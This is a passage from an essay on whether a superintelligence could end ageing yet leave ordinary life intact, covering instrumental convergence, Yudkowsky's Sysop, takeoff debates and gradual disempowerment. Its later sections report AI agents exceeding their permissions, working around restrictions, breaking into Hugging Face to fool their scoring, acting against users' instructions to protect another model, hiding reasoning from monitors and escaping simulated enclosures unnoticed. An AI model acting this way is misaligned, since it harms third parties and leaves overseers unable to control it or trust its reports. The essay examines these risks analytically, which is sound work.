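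Unequal access would also do more damage than it does now. Life expectancy is about 64 years in Africa and 80 in Northern America. That gap is already a grave injustice, and it would widen to centuries if only North Americans stopped ageing. Ageing would then no longer be a background rule, because it wouldn't apply to everyone. The people left out might reasonably think that others had decided to let them die, and politics would probably change more than if everyone died or nobody did.

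### Would a life without ageing be worth living?

Even if everyone had the treatment and institutions adapted, people might find that life had lost its point. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for this in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay about a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine has taken an elixir that has kept her 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and bored, and finally refuses another dose and dies.

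Bernard Williams thought her boredom was inevitable. People have what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, which give them a reason to stay alive. He argued that someone whose character stayed the same would eventually exhaust these desires. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, the life ahead might not offer what she now wants to survive for.

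In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that only some pleasures wear out. A person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has no reason to prove it again, but she can enjoy music, good food, sex or prayer any number of times if she spaces them out. Fischer also thought that a changing character was no great obstacle, since most people of 20 hope to reach 70 even though they know they will want different things by then.

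Fischer's reply shows that a very long life could stay pleasant. It is less clear that pleasures such as a good dinner give anyone a reason to live another century, which is what Bernard Williams was asking for. But the play isn't strong evidence for Williams's view, because its heroine outlives everyone she loves. In a world without ageing, her friends and children could live as long as she did.

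His argument is also against living forever, not against ending ageing. He thought death was a misfortune for anyone who still had categorical desires, and most people who die at 80 probably have some. Without ageing, people would live for about 1,000 years on average before an accident killed them. Those who had had enough of life could presumably choose to die, so they would lose something only if they weren't allowed to.

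The bioethicist Leon Kass objects even to much smaller extensions of life. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), he argued that people take life seriously because their days are numbered, and he thought love, beauty and courage depend on mortality too. He doubted that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games. He also worried that people who could live indefinitely would lose interest in having children and making room for them.

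Courage, at least, would survive, since someone who ran into a burning house would be risking hundreds of years of life instead of a few decades. The fall in child mortality also counts against Kass, because parents don't seem to love their children less now that they expect them to live. His worry that the old wouldn't make room for the young is more convincing, since senior jobs would rarely become vacant, but firms and governments could fix that with term limits.

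Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer who took part in the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, was harsher about arguments like these. He asked whether people can enjoy being healthy only because someone else might die in agony, and compared such thinking to a prisoner's excuses for not trying to escape. He expected some people to waste their extra time or end their lives. But he thought many who now feel too old to learn the violin or mathematics would take them up if they had centuries ahead.

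The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, was willing to end death even if Kass was right. He would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that ended loneliness, disease and death but might make life banal. We may not be able to avoid the choice by curing the diseases of old age while keeping lifespans as they are. *Tragedy and delight* points out that slowing ageing would both relieve suffering on an enormous scale and lengthen life, so rejecting the longer lives would mean accepting the suffering too.

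### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Ending death would give people more time but leave them with many problems to solve. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case, a "solved world" where technology can do everything that people now do for a practical reason. In the shallow form of this redundancy, people lose paid work but still have practical reasons to exercise, decorate their homes and bring up their children. In the deep form, they lose those reasons too, because a pill keeps them fit, a machine predicts their taste in curtains better than they can, and a robot is a better parent.

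Bostrom thinks such people could still be happy and enjoy beauty, learning and one another's company. Purpose is harder to keep, but they could create it artificially by adopting goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of dropping the ball in the hole by hand. Some existing purposes might also survive. For example, if a widow wants her son to light a candle for his father, a robot can't do it for him.

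A superintelligence that changed only background rules wouldn't create a solved world, so people wouldn't have to rely on these purposes alone, which may seem inadequate to someone who wants to cure cancer. They would still have to earn a living and repair their roofs, and a failing marriage would be as hard to save as before. They would lose only the purposes that depend on disease and death, such as medicine and much of nursing. The danger Bostrom describes would arise only if the superintelligence answered every request for help, as the Culture's Minds do.

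### What would people still recognise?

Daily life would probably change least. People who had stopped ageing would still cook, commute and argue about chores. They might become terrified of accidents. Driving about 80 miles in the United States carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, which shortens life by an average of 26 minutes for someone with 50 years left and almost nine hours for someone with 1,000 years left. But people don't seem to reason this way now, since many twenty-year-olds drive more recklessly than seventy-year-olds despite having far more life to lose.

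Institutions would change most, because pensions, life sentences and lifelong appointments all depend on people dying roughly when they do now. Some might change while keeping their names. For example, a pension could become a payment that people take for ten years in every fifty, which would have little in common with today's pensions except that the recipient isn't working.

The meaning of a life would partly change. The people and pursuits that matter to someone at 40 could matter just as much at 400. But the familiar order of school, work, children and retirement would no longer make sense, and people would have to choose an order for themselves. Promises would also mean something different, even if their wording stayed the same. If each partner had a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in any year, a couple who married until death would be promising each other an average of 500 years.

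## Would a superintelligence stop at a few rules?

Ordinary life could survive the end of ageing only if the superintelligence that ended ageing went no further. Though capable of far more, it would have to never want to do more, and it would have to enforce its rules without taking control of anything else.

A system that could repair the cells in every human body could presumably also rewrite memories or stop hearts. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI would have to decide "not only the future, but how much of the future should be decided". He thought a benevolent AI should gain as much power as possible, as fast as possible. In his view, people fear power because humans evolved to abuse it, and an AI needn't have that flaw. On this account, the AI would use very little of its almost unlimited power.

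### Why an AI with a modest goal might want everything

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid harm to themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these "drives". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge, while an agent can do something only because it is useful, as people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble.

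Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about the digits of pi, and more intelligence wouldn't make it kinder.

A small goal might not limit what an AI would do. Bostrom points out that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to collect resources from the rest of the universe. It could use them to calculate better plans for the planet and to build stronger defences around it. Expansion would also take few resources to start, because a single self-copying space probe would be enough. This counts against Nielsen's suggestion that a superintelligence might settle in a niche people hardly use, which relies on something like the assumption that a small goal would keep an AI's actions small.

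The same problem arises for a goal that an AI could complete. In Bostrom's example, an AI that has made exactly 32 paperclips can keep checking the count and acquiring resources to check again. Suppose an AI wants nobody to age and thinks there is a 1% chance that its treatment has failed somewhere. Each round of checks and repairs halves that chance. If it sees no downside to these rounds, it always has a reason to do another. If it considers the intrusion of each round as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure, it stops after six. It stops only because it minds intruding, so its designers would have to make sure that it does.

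An expanding superintelligence would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets and 0.0003% of the mass of the solar system. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare the planet and the sunlight that reaches it, but one that didn't care at all would have no reason to.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world. It cites AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances of proving a mathematical conjecture. In the version Yudkowsky discusses, the conjecture is the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician proved that hypothesis with Claude's help, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified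 the proof. Claude took over nothing in the process, which shows that the task doesn't require a takeover. But Claude had no means of turning the planet into computers, so we can't tell what a system with that option would choose.

### How much does instrumental convergence predict?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this means most agents would seize it. Money would help him in many ways, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone predicting catastrophe would have to show that AIs would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. He finds that the leading arguments don't show this, though it could still be true.

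Thorstad discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it and explained that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely.

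It would probably understand them. The disagreement is about whether it would care. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* notes that an intelligent AI might correctly predict people's disapproval and go ahead anyway. What a model says in conversation is also weak evidence of what it would do if it had the power to act.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state precisely what is true in the idea that agents tend to seek power. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes and asks what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do. Suppose one choice leads to a single fixed outcome and another keeps nine other outcomes available. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it will keep its options open 90% of the time. With 999 other outcomes, it will do so 99.9% of the time.

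Many real choices are harder to rank, because different agents want different kinds of power. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants to bring about its few favourites. A superintelligence that changed only background rules would be the first kind. It would accept almost any way of living as long as nobody aged, but it would still want enough power to prevent a few disasters.

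Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which this superintelligence would have. Most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they expected to do very well without it or had to sacrifice a lot to get it. But he doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be random. Developers might give them values that make them averse to seeking power, or harmless when they have it.

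Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance. People who run their own lives leave a great deal to chance, so to stop at a few rules, a superintelligence would have to value their freedom enough to overcome this bias.

### Would its restraint last?

Instrumental convergence partly supports the background-rules scenario. An agent usually has a reason to keep its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A superintelligence that wanted to change only a few rules would therefore try to keep that goal, but it would try just as hard to keep any goal its designers had given it by mistake.

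It would also have to preserve its values while rewriting itself. *What I Think, If Not Why* calls for methods that could guarantee an AI's values through a billion successive changes. If each change had a one-in-ten-billion chance of corrupting them, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. Ordinary testing couldn't detect an error rate that low, which is one reason Yudkowsky wanted something closer to a proof.

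An AI that kept a promise only because cooperation benefited it would have no reason to continue once it was powerful enough to do better alone. It would have to value restraint for its own sake. Bostrom notes that an agent might make keeping its word a final goal so that others could trust it in a deal, but this works only if they can check that it has done so. He also lists other reasons why an all-powerful AI might decline to develop some technology, and the most useful one here is a final value that forbids it.

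### The Sysop Scenario

Even an AI with lasting restraint would have to protect its rules from other AIs. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed doing this with a "Sysop", which he called "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". The Sysop would be a superintelligence that acted as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and later for all of human space.

People could ask the Sysop for almost anything, including superintelligence of their own. It would refuse to kill someone, give anyone more than their share of resources, or upgrade people against their will. Those who disliked feeling supervised could have an interface they never noticed. People could do whatever they liked with their own property, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. If some people stayed on Earth as ordinary humans,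 the Sysop would stay there too, though he hoped it would be unobtrusive.

This was more generous than his later idea of an AI that changes the rules and fades away. A Sysop that grants requests could make human effort feel pointless, as the Culture's Minds do, even if it never interfered.

Yudkowsky's argument for the Sysop began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people have become software and live in independent communities called polises. He asked why the polises would all stay peaceful. If attack is easier than defence, a single aggressor can destroy everyone without strong enough protection. If defence is easier, a ruler can torture trillions of people inside an impregnable polis and nobody can rescue them. He thought one underlying authority, the Sysop, could prevent both.

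He compared the danger of attack to turning over cards. Most new superintelligences might be good, but anyone who turns over enough cards will eventually reach the ace of spades. If each of n superintelligences independently has a probability p of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance that each is an aggressor | Among 10 | Among 100 | Among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
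| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

These figures depend on the superintelligences being independent of one another. If all 100 were copies of one design, they might all be safe or all be aggressors, and the chance of having any aggressors would stay near 1%. Even if an aggressor appeared, it might not win, because the earlier superintelligences would have had longer to prepare and could join forces against it.

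A Sysop is as likely to be bad as any other superintelligence. If that chance is 1%, relying on one Sysop is much safer than letting 100 superintelligences compete in a world where a single aggressor can destroy everyone. But if defence is easier, 100 separate polises would leave about 1% of people under a bad ruler on average, while a single Sysop would create a 1% chance of everyone living under one. The average harm is the same, but separate polises make it much less likely that most people are harmed. Yudkowsky accepted that such facts could count against a Sysop, and he didn't want programmers to decide the matter in advance.

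### The rule against rivals

If the card-deck argument is right, a superintelligence couldn't safely end ageing and then disappear. Suppose it disappeared anyway, and each year afterwards there was a 1% chance that somebody would build an AI that killed everyone. The average remaining life of people who had stopped ageing would then fall from about 1,000 years to about 91.

The short list of new rules would therefore also have to ban building a rival superintelligence. The superintelligence, or something it left behind, would need sole power to enforce that ban. Most people might never notice it because they would never try to build a superintelligence, but it would severely restrict AI researchers.

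The rules might also grow to include a law of property and a limit on having children. Yudkowsky imagined giving each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system. If the Sysop divided everything again each time software people copied themselves, they could copy themselves into poverty within seconds. He suggested keeping track of property after the first division and requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen enough resources to live on.

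Some of these rules would be easy to apply and others wouldn't. A ban on computers above a certain size is simple enough for people to understand and plan around, but to enforce a ban on torturing simulated minds, something has to recognise a mind and decide whether it is suffering.

In a later online discussion, one participant suggested that a secure operating system for matter needn't be a powerful AI pursuing its own goals. Another asked how it could then stop superintelligent people from running torture simulations. It would have to know what counted as torture and find the simulations despite brilliant efforts to hide them. The first participant conceded that the system would need enough intelligence to do that.

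Another proposal in the same discussion was to verify each powerful agent's goals and then trust it without supervision. With a trillion agents, keeping the chance of even one failure to 1% would require checks that fail for only about one agent in 100 trillion. A third comment pointed out that every such agent would need the enforcer's values as a kind of conscience. This might make outside policing unnecessary, but giving people a new conscience would go far beyond changing the background rules.

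### Hanson's charge and Yudkowsky's reply

People might object to the new rules even if they worked perfectly. In 2008, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky wanted to give an AI his own preferences and put everyone under its control. Yudkowsky planned to have the AI follow a process that considered what all of humanity would want. Hanson answered that choosing the process still expressed a preference, perhaps a very good one, and that many people would see the attempt to create such an AI as an act of war against them.

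In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky replied that nobody could fairly call his hoped-for AI a god ruling over people unless they also called ageing and death a malevolent god. People already live under rules they didn't choose and can't change. He later added that someone who offers to divide a pie fairly isn't morally equivalent to someone who takes the whole pie, even though both act on their own values.

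His reply shows that the new rules might be no more oppressive than the old ones. But unlike ageing, the AI would be somebody's responsibility, and people can reasonably ask who gave its builders the right to change the rules. The builders could answer that once they were able to end ageing, letting people die of it would also be a choice.

Hanson's objection is also a prediction about how others would react. A government that discovered the project would have to decide what to do before anyone could check whether the AI was benevolent, so it might attack a project it would have welcomed had it known the outcome. One commenter on the post warned that if the takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Someone replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but wouldn't be unprecedented. Another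 commenter then asked what would happen if an insider threatened to go public unless the AI's values included some favourite cause.

A gradual takeoff would make this problem harder to avoid, since more people would have time to notice and object. It would also give the builders time to ask for consent.

### Letting humanity choose the rules

Yudkowsky's answer to who should choose was Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The programmers would have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought their views through, rather than give it a list of good things such as freedom or happiness. The AI would then look for wishes that agreed and replace its own code with whatever had the most coherent support.

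In the 2004 paper on the idea, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects what he wants better than giving him box A. The paper also recommends that the AI should need stronger agreement to make a change than to rule one out. Only changes with very wide support would then get through, which makes a short list of rules more likely. For example, curing cancer might pass easily, but redesigning human emotions probably wouldn't.

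But Yudkowsky couldn't promise that the result would be a few background rules, because he had ruled out writing that hope into the AI. On reflection, humanity might want much more intervention, or might want ageing left alone. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* wondered whether human ideas of goodness still make sense for a being with almost unlimited power, or whether following them at that scale could produce something monstrous.

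The method also makes it hard for anyone to reject the result. Fred can open box B and see the diamond, but someone who objects to the end of ageing might be told that a wiser version of herself approves of it, and she would have no way to check. No actual person would vote on the result, so Coherent Extrapolated Volition might be fair without people having agreed to it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited system in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His "AI Nanny" would be only somewhat more intelligent than people but have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would prevent technologies that threatened this work. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence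 or doing things that most people would oppose. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The AI Nanny comes close to the background-rules scenario, but it would watch everyone in order to stop a few people from building something more powerful. It might also be unable to end ageing, since it would be only slightly cleverer than people. If it did succeed, and the only remaining risk of death was a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, about 82% of people would outlive its 200-year term and then have to trust its successor.

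*A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most plans for AI reflect the broadly liberal outlook of their writers, and that more of what people already have should be conserved. Someone with a conservative outlook might oppose ending ageing at all, because even if it were one of only a few rules to change, it would radically alter families, careers and inheritance.

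### Could current methods produce such an AI?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods wouldn't give a superintelligence these values or any others its builders chose. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so the goals it ends up with may be only loosely related to what they rewarded. The book compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later satisfied that taste by inventing sweeteners with almost no calories.

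Small versions of this problem are common. Thorstad describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys, so where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that broader training should leave less room for these mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes that show up in training, but an AI trained to respect people's choices might have learned only to avoid complaints, and the difference might not matter until it could prevent people from complaining.

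Recent incidents show that today's models don't reliably respect limits. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. An earlier Anthropic report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), described how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

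These incidents are evidence only about today's models, and a superintelligence might have quite different motives. A model that gets around an obstacle to finish a task isn't necessarily seeking power. But in other tests, Anthropic found models acting against a user's instructions to pursue goals of their own, such as protecting another model. It has also reported substantial progress in reducing harmful behaviour in its earlier tests involving blackmail.

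Better results in tests like these would be encouraging, but they couldn't settle whether a superintelligence would stop at a few rules. A system too weak to take over will leave people in charge whether or not it wants to. Developers could observe restraint directly only by giving a system the power to take over and seeing what it did.

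## Does a gradual arrival keep people safe and in control?

A gradual takeoff is safer because it gives people a chance to learn whether an AI would try to take over before one is powerful enough to succeed. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, the first one to deceive its developers or escape from a test will probably do it badly. The developers can work out what went wrong, governments can pass laws, and everyone gets several attempts at solving the problem, while a sudden jump would allow only one. Small steps also make each new system easier to predict from the one before.

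How much a gradual arrival helps also depends on its speed. Suppose the damage that a runaway AI could do grows tenfold every year, and a government needs three years to pass and enforce a law. If the first serious accident costs $10 million, another could cost $10 billion by the time the law takes effect. If the damage grew tenfold every decade instead, the second accident would cost about $20 million.

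Early failures are also useful only if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. An AI that behaved well only because it still needed people might behave that way for years, which could persuade everyone to stop worrying.

### Could a small lead be enough to take over?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even in a smooth takeoff, a modest lead could let one project dominate all the others. Many people who expect a smooth takeoff think power would stay divided, because the leading project would always have rivals close behind.

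Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. He thought that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910, and that one warship of a new type could often have sunk a whole fleet of older ones. A 30-year lead was therefore probably enough to conquer the world, although no country ever had one. Christiano expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. At that pace, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to take over, even if Christiano was right about the pace.

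One commenter objected that a German army sent back to 1910 would have collapsed without the trade and supplies it relied on. A leading AI project would similarly need other people's chip factories and power stations, at least at first.

Kokotajlo didn't think the leader would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything its rivals published while keeping its own discoveries secret. He expected research to speed up much more than spying, which still depends on people. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

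Christiano replied that secrecy is expensive, because a company that won't sell its technology earns less. It can then buy fewer computers and less of other people's technology, so rivals that trade will overtake it. He also thought that AI progress depended heavily on computing power, energy and data, and that no project could dominate these unless it was already a large part of the world economy. Companies have since avoided some of the cost of secrecy by selling access to their models without revealing how they work. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money this way while holding back models more capable than any they sell.

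Kokotajlo found a more serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world makes 100 important discoveries a year, and the leading project has 300 that nobody else knows about. Its rivals need three years to catch up. If research then speeds up tenfold, they can catch up in less than four months. The leader would now need 3,000 secret discoveries to stay three years ahead, as many as a 30-year lead required at the old pace.

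A project that did a large share of the world's research might still manage it. If it makes 30% of all discoveries and keeps them secret while its rivals publish everything, its stock of secrets grows from 300 to 3,000 in nine years when research runs at ten times the old pace, or in about eleven months at a hundred times. Kokotajlo still thinks a 30% share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

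By then Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that wouldn't have to be stronger than the country, because it would gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, quite possibly after its own AIs had gained control of the company.

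### Could people lose influence without anyone seizing it?

People might also lose power without a single winner or an attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. AI could remove that dependence even if its abilities improved gradually and no AI tried to seize power.

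In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies sell coffee to people who have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, much of that income would stop. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and students would have less reason to learn skills that AI would soon have.

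Workers could even become richer while losing influence. If output grew tenfold while labour's share of it fell from 60% to 12%, workers would earn twice as much in total as before. If their share fell to 3%, they would earn half as much as before and have to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

Culture has also depended on people. An idea that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be. If AI systems wrote, chose and spread most songs, news and ideologies, an idea could keep spreading while harming everyone who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder version of this future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence within the countries around them.

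Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't safely antagonise all of them. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government with automated police and an income from taxing AI companies might have little reason to listen to voters.

Each of these losses could make the others worse. Companies that AI had made rich could pay for lobbying and advertising against limits on AI. Attempts to help might also backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would be less poor, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Ending disease wouldn't prevent any of this, since people could live in perfect health for centuries even if their votes had stopped mattering.

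Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that almost nobody in these scenarios fights back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements against AI. He adds that people act on what they expect. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of a coming superintelligence could similarly cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before anyone had built a superintelligence.

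Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they doubt it would last, because countries and companies that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. Jedlička is right that this doesn't show people would lose every struggle. But that makes the future less predictable, not safer. A revolt against AI might succeed, or it might start a war, and gradual progress in AI's abilities would then have led to an abrupt change in society.

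Another reply is that people could live on shares in AI companies instead of wages, but most people own few shares, and ownership may not protect their power for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. They suggest giving people AI delegates that would bargain for them at machine speed. This seems more promising, but it would work only if people could tell whether their delegates were loyal.

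### Would good safeguards last?

An argument on the forum LessWrong starts from much more favourable assumptions: takeoff is smooth, the first powerful AIs care about people to some extent, defence keeps up with attack, and Earth becomes a protected zone. Its prediction is that most people would still die, or have to become software, within roughly 10 to 80 years.

A gradual arrival could still endanger people through a kind of natural selection. AIs would design successors, and some would want more resources than others. While much of the solar system was unclaimed, the kinder AIs could easily leave Earth alone. But the greedier ones would collect more resources and produce more successors, most of them also greedy. Once the unclaimed matter ran out, Earth would be one of the few things left to take, and the AIs that wanted to protect it might no longer be strong enough. Because AIs could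 go through many generations in a year, all this could happen within a human lifetime.

How soon unkind AIs outnumber kind ones depends on how much kindness reduces the number of successors an AI produces. Suppose 1% of AIs devote no resources to people, and they produce 100 successors for every 95 produced by the same number of kind AIs. The unkind AIs would become the majority after about 90 generations, or seven and a half years at one generation a month. If kindness meant only one fewer successor in 1,000, it would take nearly 4,600 generations, or about 380 years. Leaving Earth alone might reduce the number even less, because Earth is a tiny part of the solar system.

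Selection also needs differences to act on. Animals pass on random mutations, but an AI could copy its goals exactly, and it would usually have a reason to. If every powerful AI cared about people and made perfect copies, greed might never appear. Superintelligences might also foresee the problem and agree on a permanent rule against it. They would have to agree while those that cared about people were still the strongest, and something like Yudkowsky's Sysop would have to enforce the rule. A smooth takeoff, which some people hope will make such an enforcer unnecessary, may therefore only postpone the need for one.

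Some people on the forum would rather deal with problems as they come up. Nobody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could have planned a safe route to nuclear weapons and the internet, and a detailed plan might have made things worse. That is a good reason to distrust plans for the distant future. But people had 233 years between those engines and the atomic bomb to deal with problems as they came up. If technology had advanced a hundred times faster, they would have had a little over two years.

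### A smooth approach with a late jump

All this assumes that takeoff stays smooth to the end. A note called *Soft-hard takeoff* distinguishes how AI progresses before takeoff from how fast takeoff is, and suggests that Christiano and Yudkowsky may have been discussing different stages. AI could transform the economy over a decade of steady improvement, then reach some critical ability and far surpass people within a few weeks.

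People would reach that moment with experienced regulators, better monitoring software and laws against many kinds of misuse. But all of that preparation would be based on weaker systems, and a decade of manageable accidents might have made people overconfident. They would also have connected AI to factories, power grids and armies by then, so a system that jumped ahead would have more to take control of.

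If a superintelligence arrived gradually, rivals might be able to resist it, since their AI would be almost as capable. If AI improves tenfold a year, a rival six months behind has a system about a third as capable as the leader's. If the leader's system then improves a thousandfold in a week, the rival's is about 1/3,000 as capable. Steady progress before a jump of that size would do little to help rivals resist afterward.

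Even experts might not see such a jump coming. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months preparing its hardest simulated cyberattack. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The simulated network had no human defenders. OpenAI's models solved the test the first time AISI used it, so no earlier scores could reveal a jump, but the speed of progress still surprised people whose job is to track it.

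### Did people learn from the warnings of 2026?

Recent events partly test the hope that small failures will teach people to prevent large ones. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to try to cheat on the test. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

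In some ways this was the sort of warning optimists hope for. The agents obtained only limited private data, and OpenAI shut them down. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and describes how the company responded. OpenAI paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release next, isolated its test computers more strictly, and began monitoring the kind of internal tests that had gone wrong. Staff are now expected to stop any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

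But OpenAI had already missed smaller warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed the gaps it knew about without understanding what the agents had been doing. The company then restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

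The response in Washington has mainly been questions and proposals. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes calls for more government testing and oversight, and a bill that would require developers to build "kill switches" for their models. In September a Senate subcommittee began examining OpenAI's response. By then Anthropic and Meta had also reported breaches by their own agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

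At a hearing on 30 September, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would hand the lead to China (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI itself wants Congress to pass mandatory rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported that Amodei had published another essay on what such a law should include. OpenAI changed its practices within weeks, while politicians were still debating what to require more than four months later.

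The protection that OpenAI strengthened most, software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags anything suspicious, is becoming less reliable. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

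Software can't flag reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the tests could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes.

AISI also told models to escape from a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

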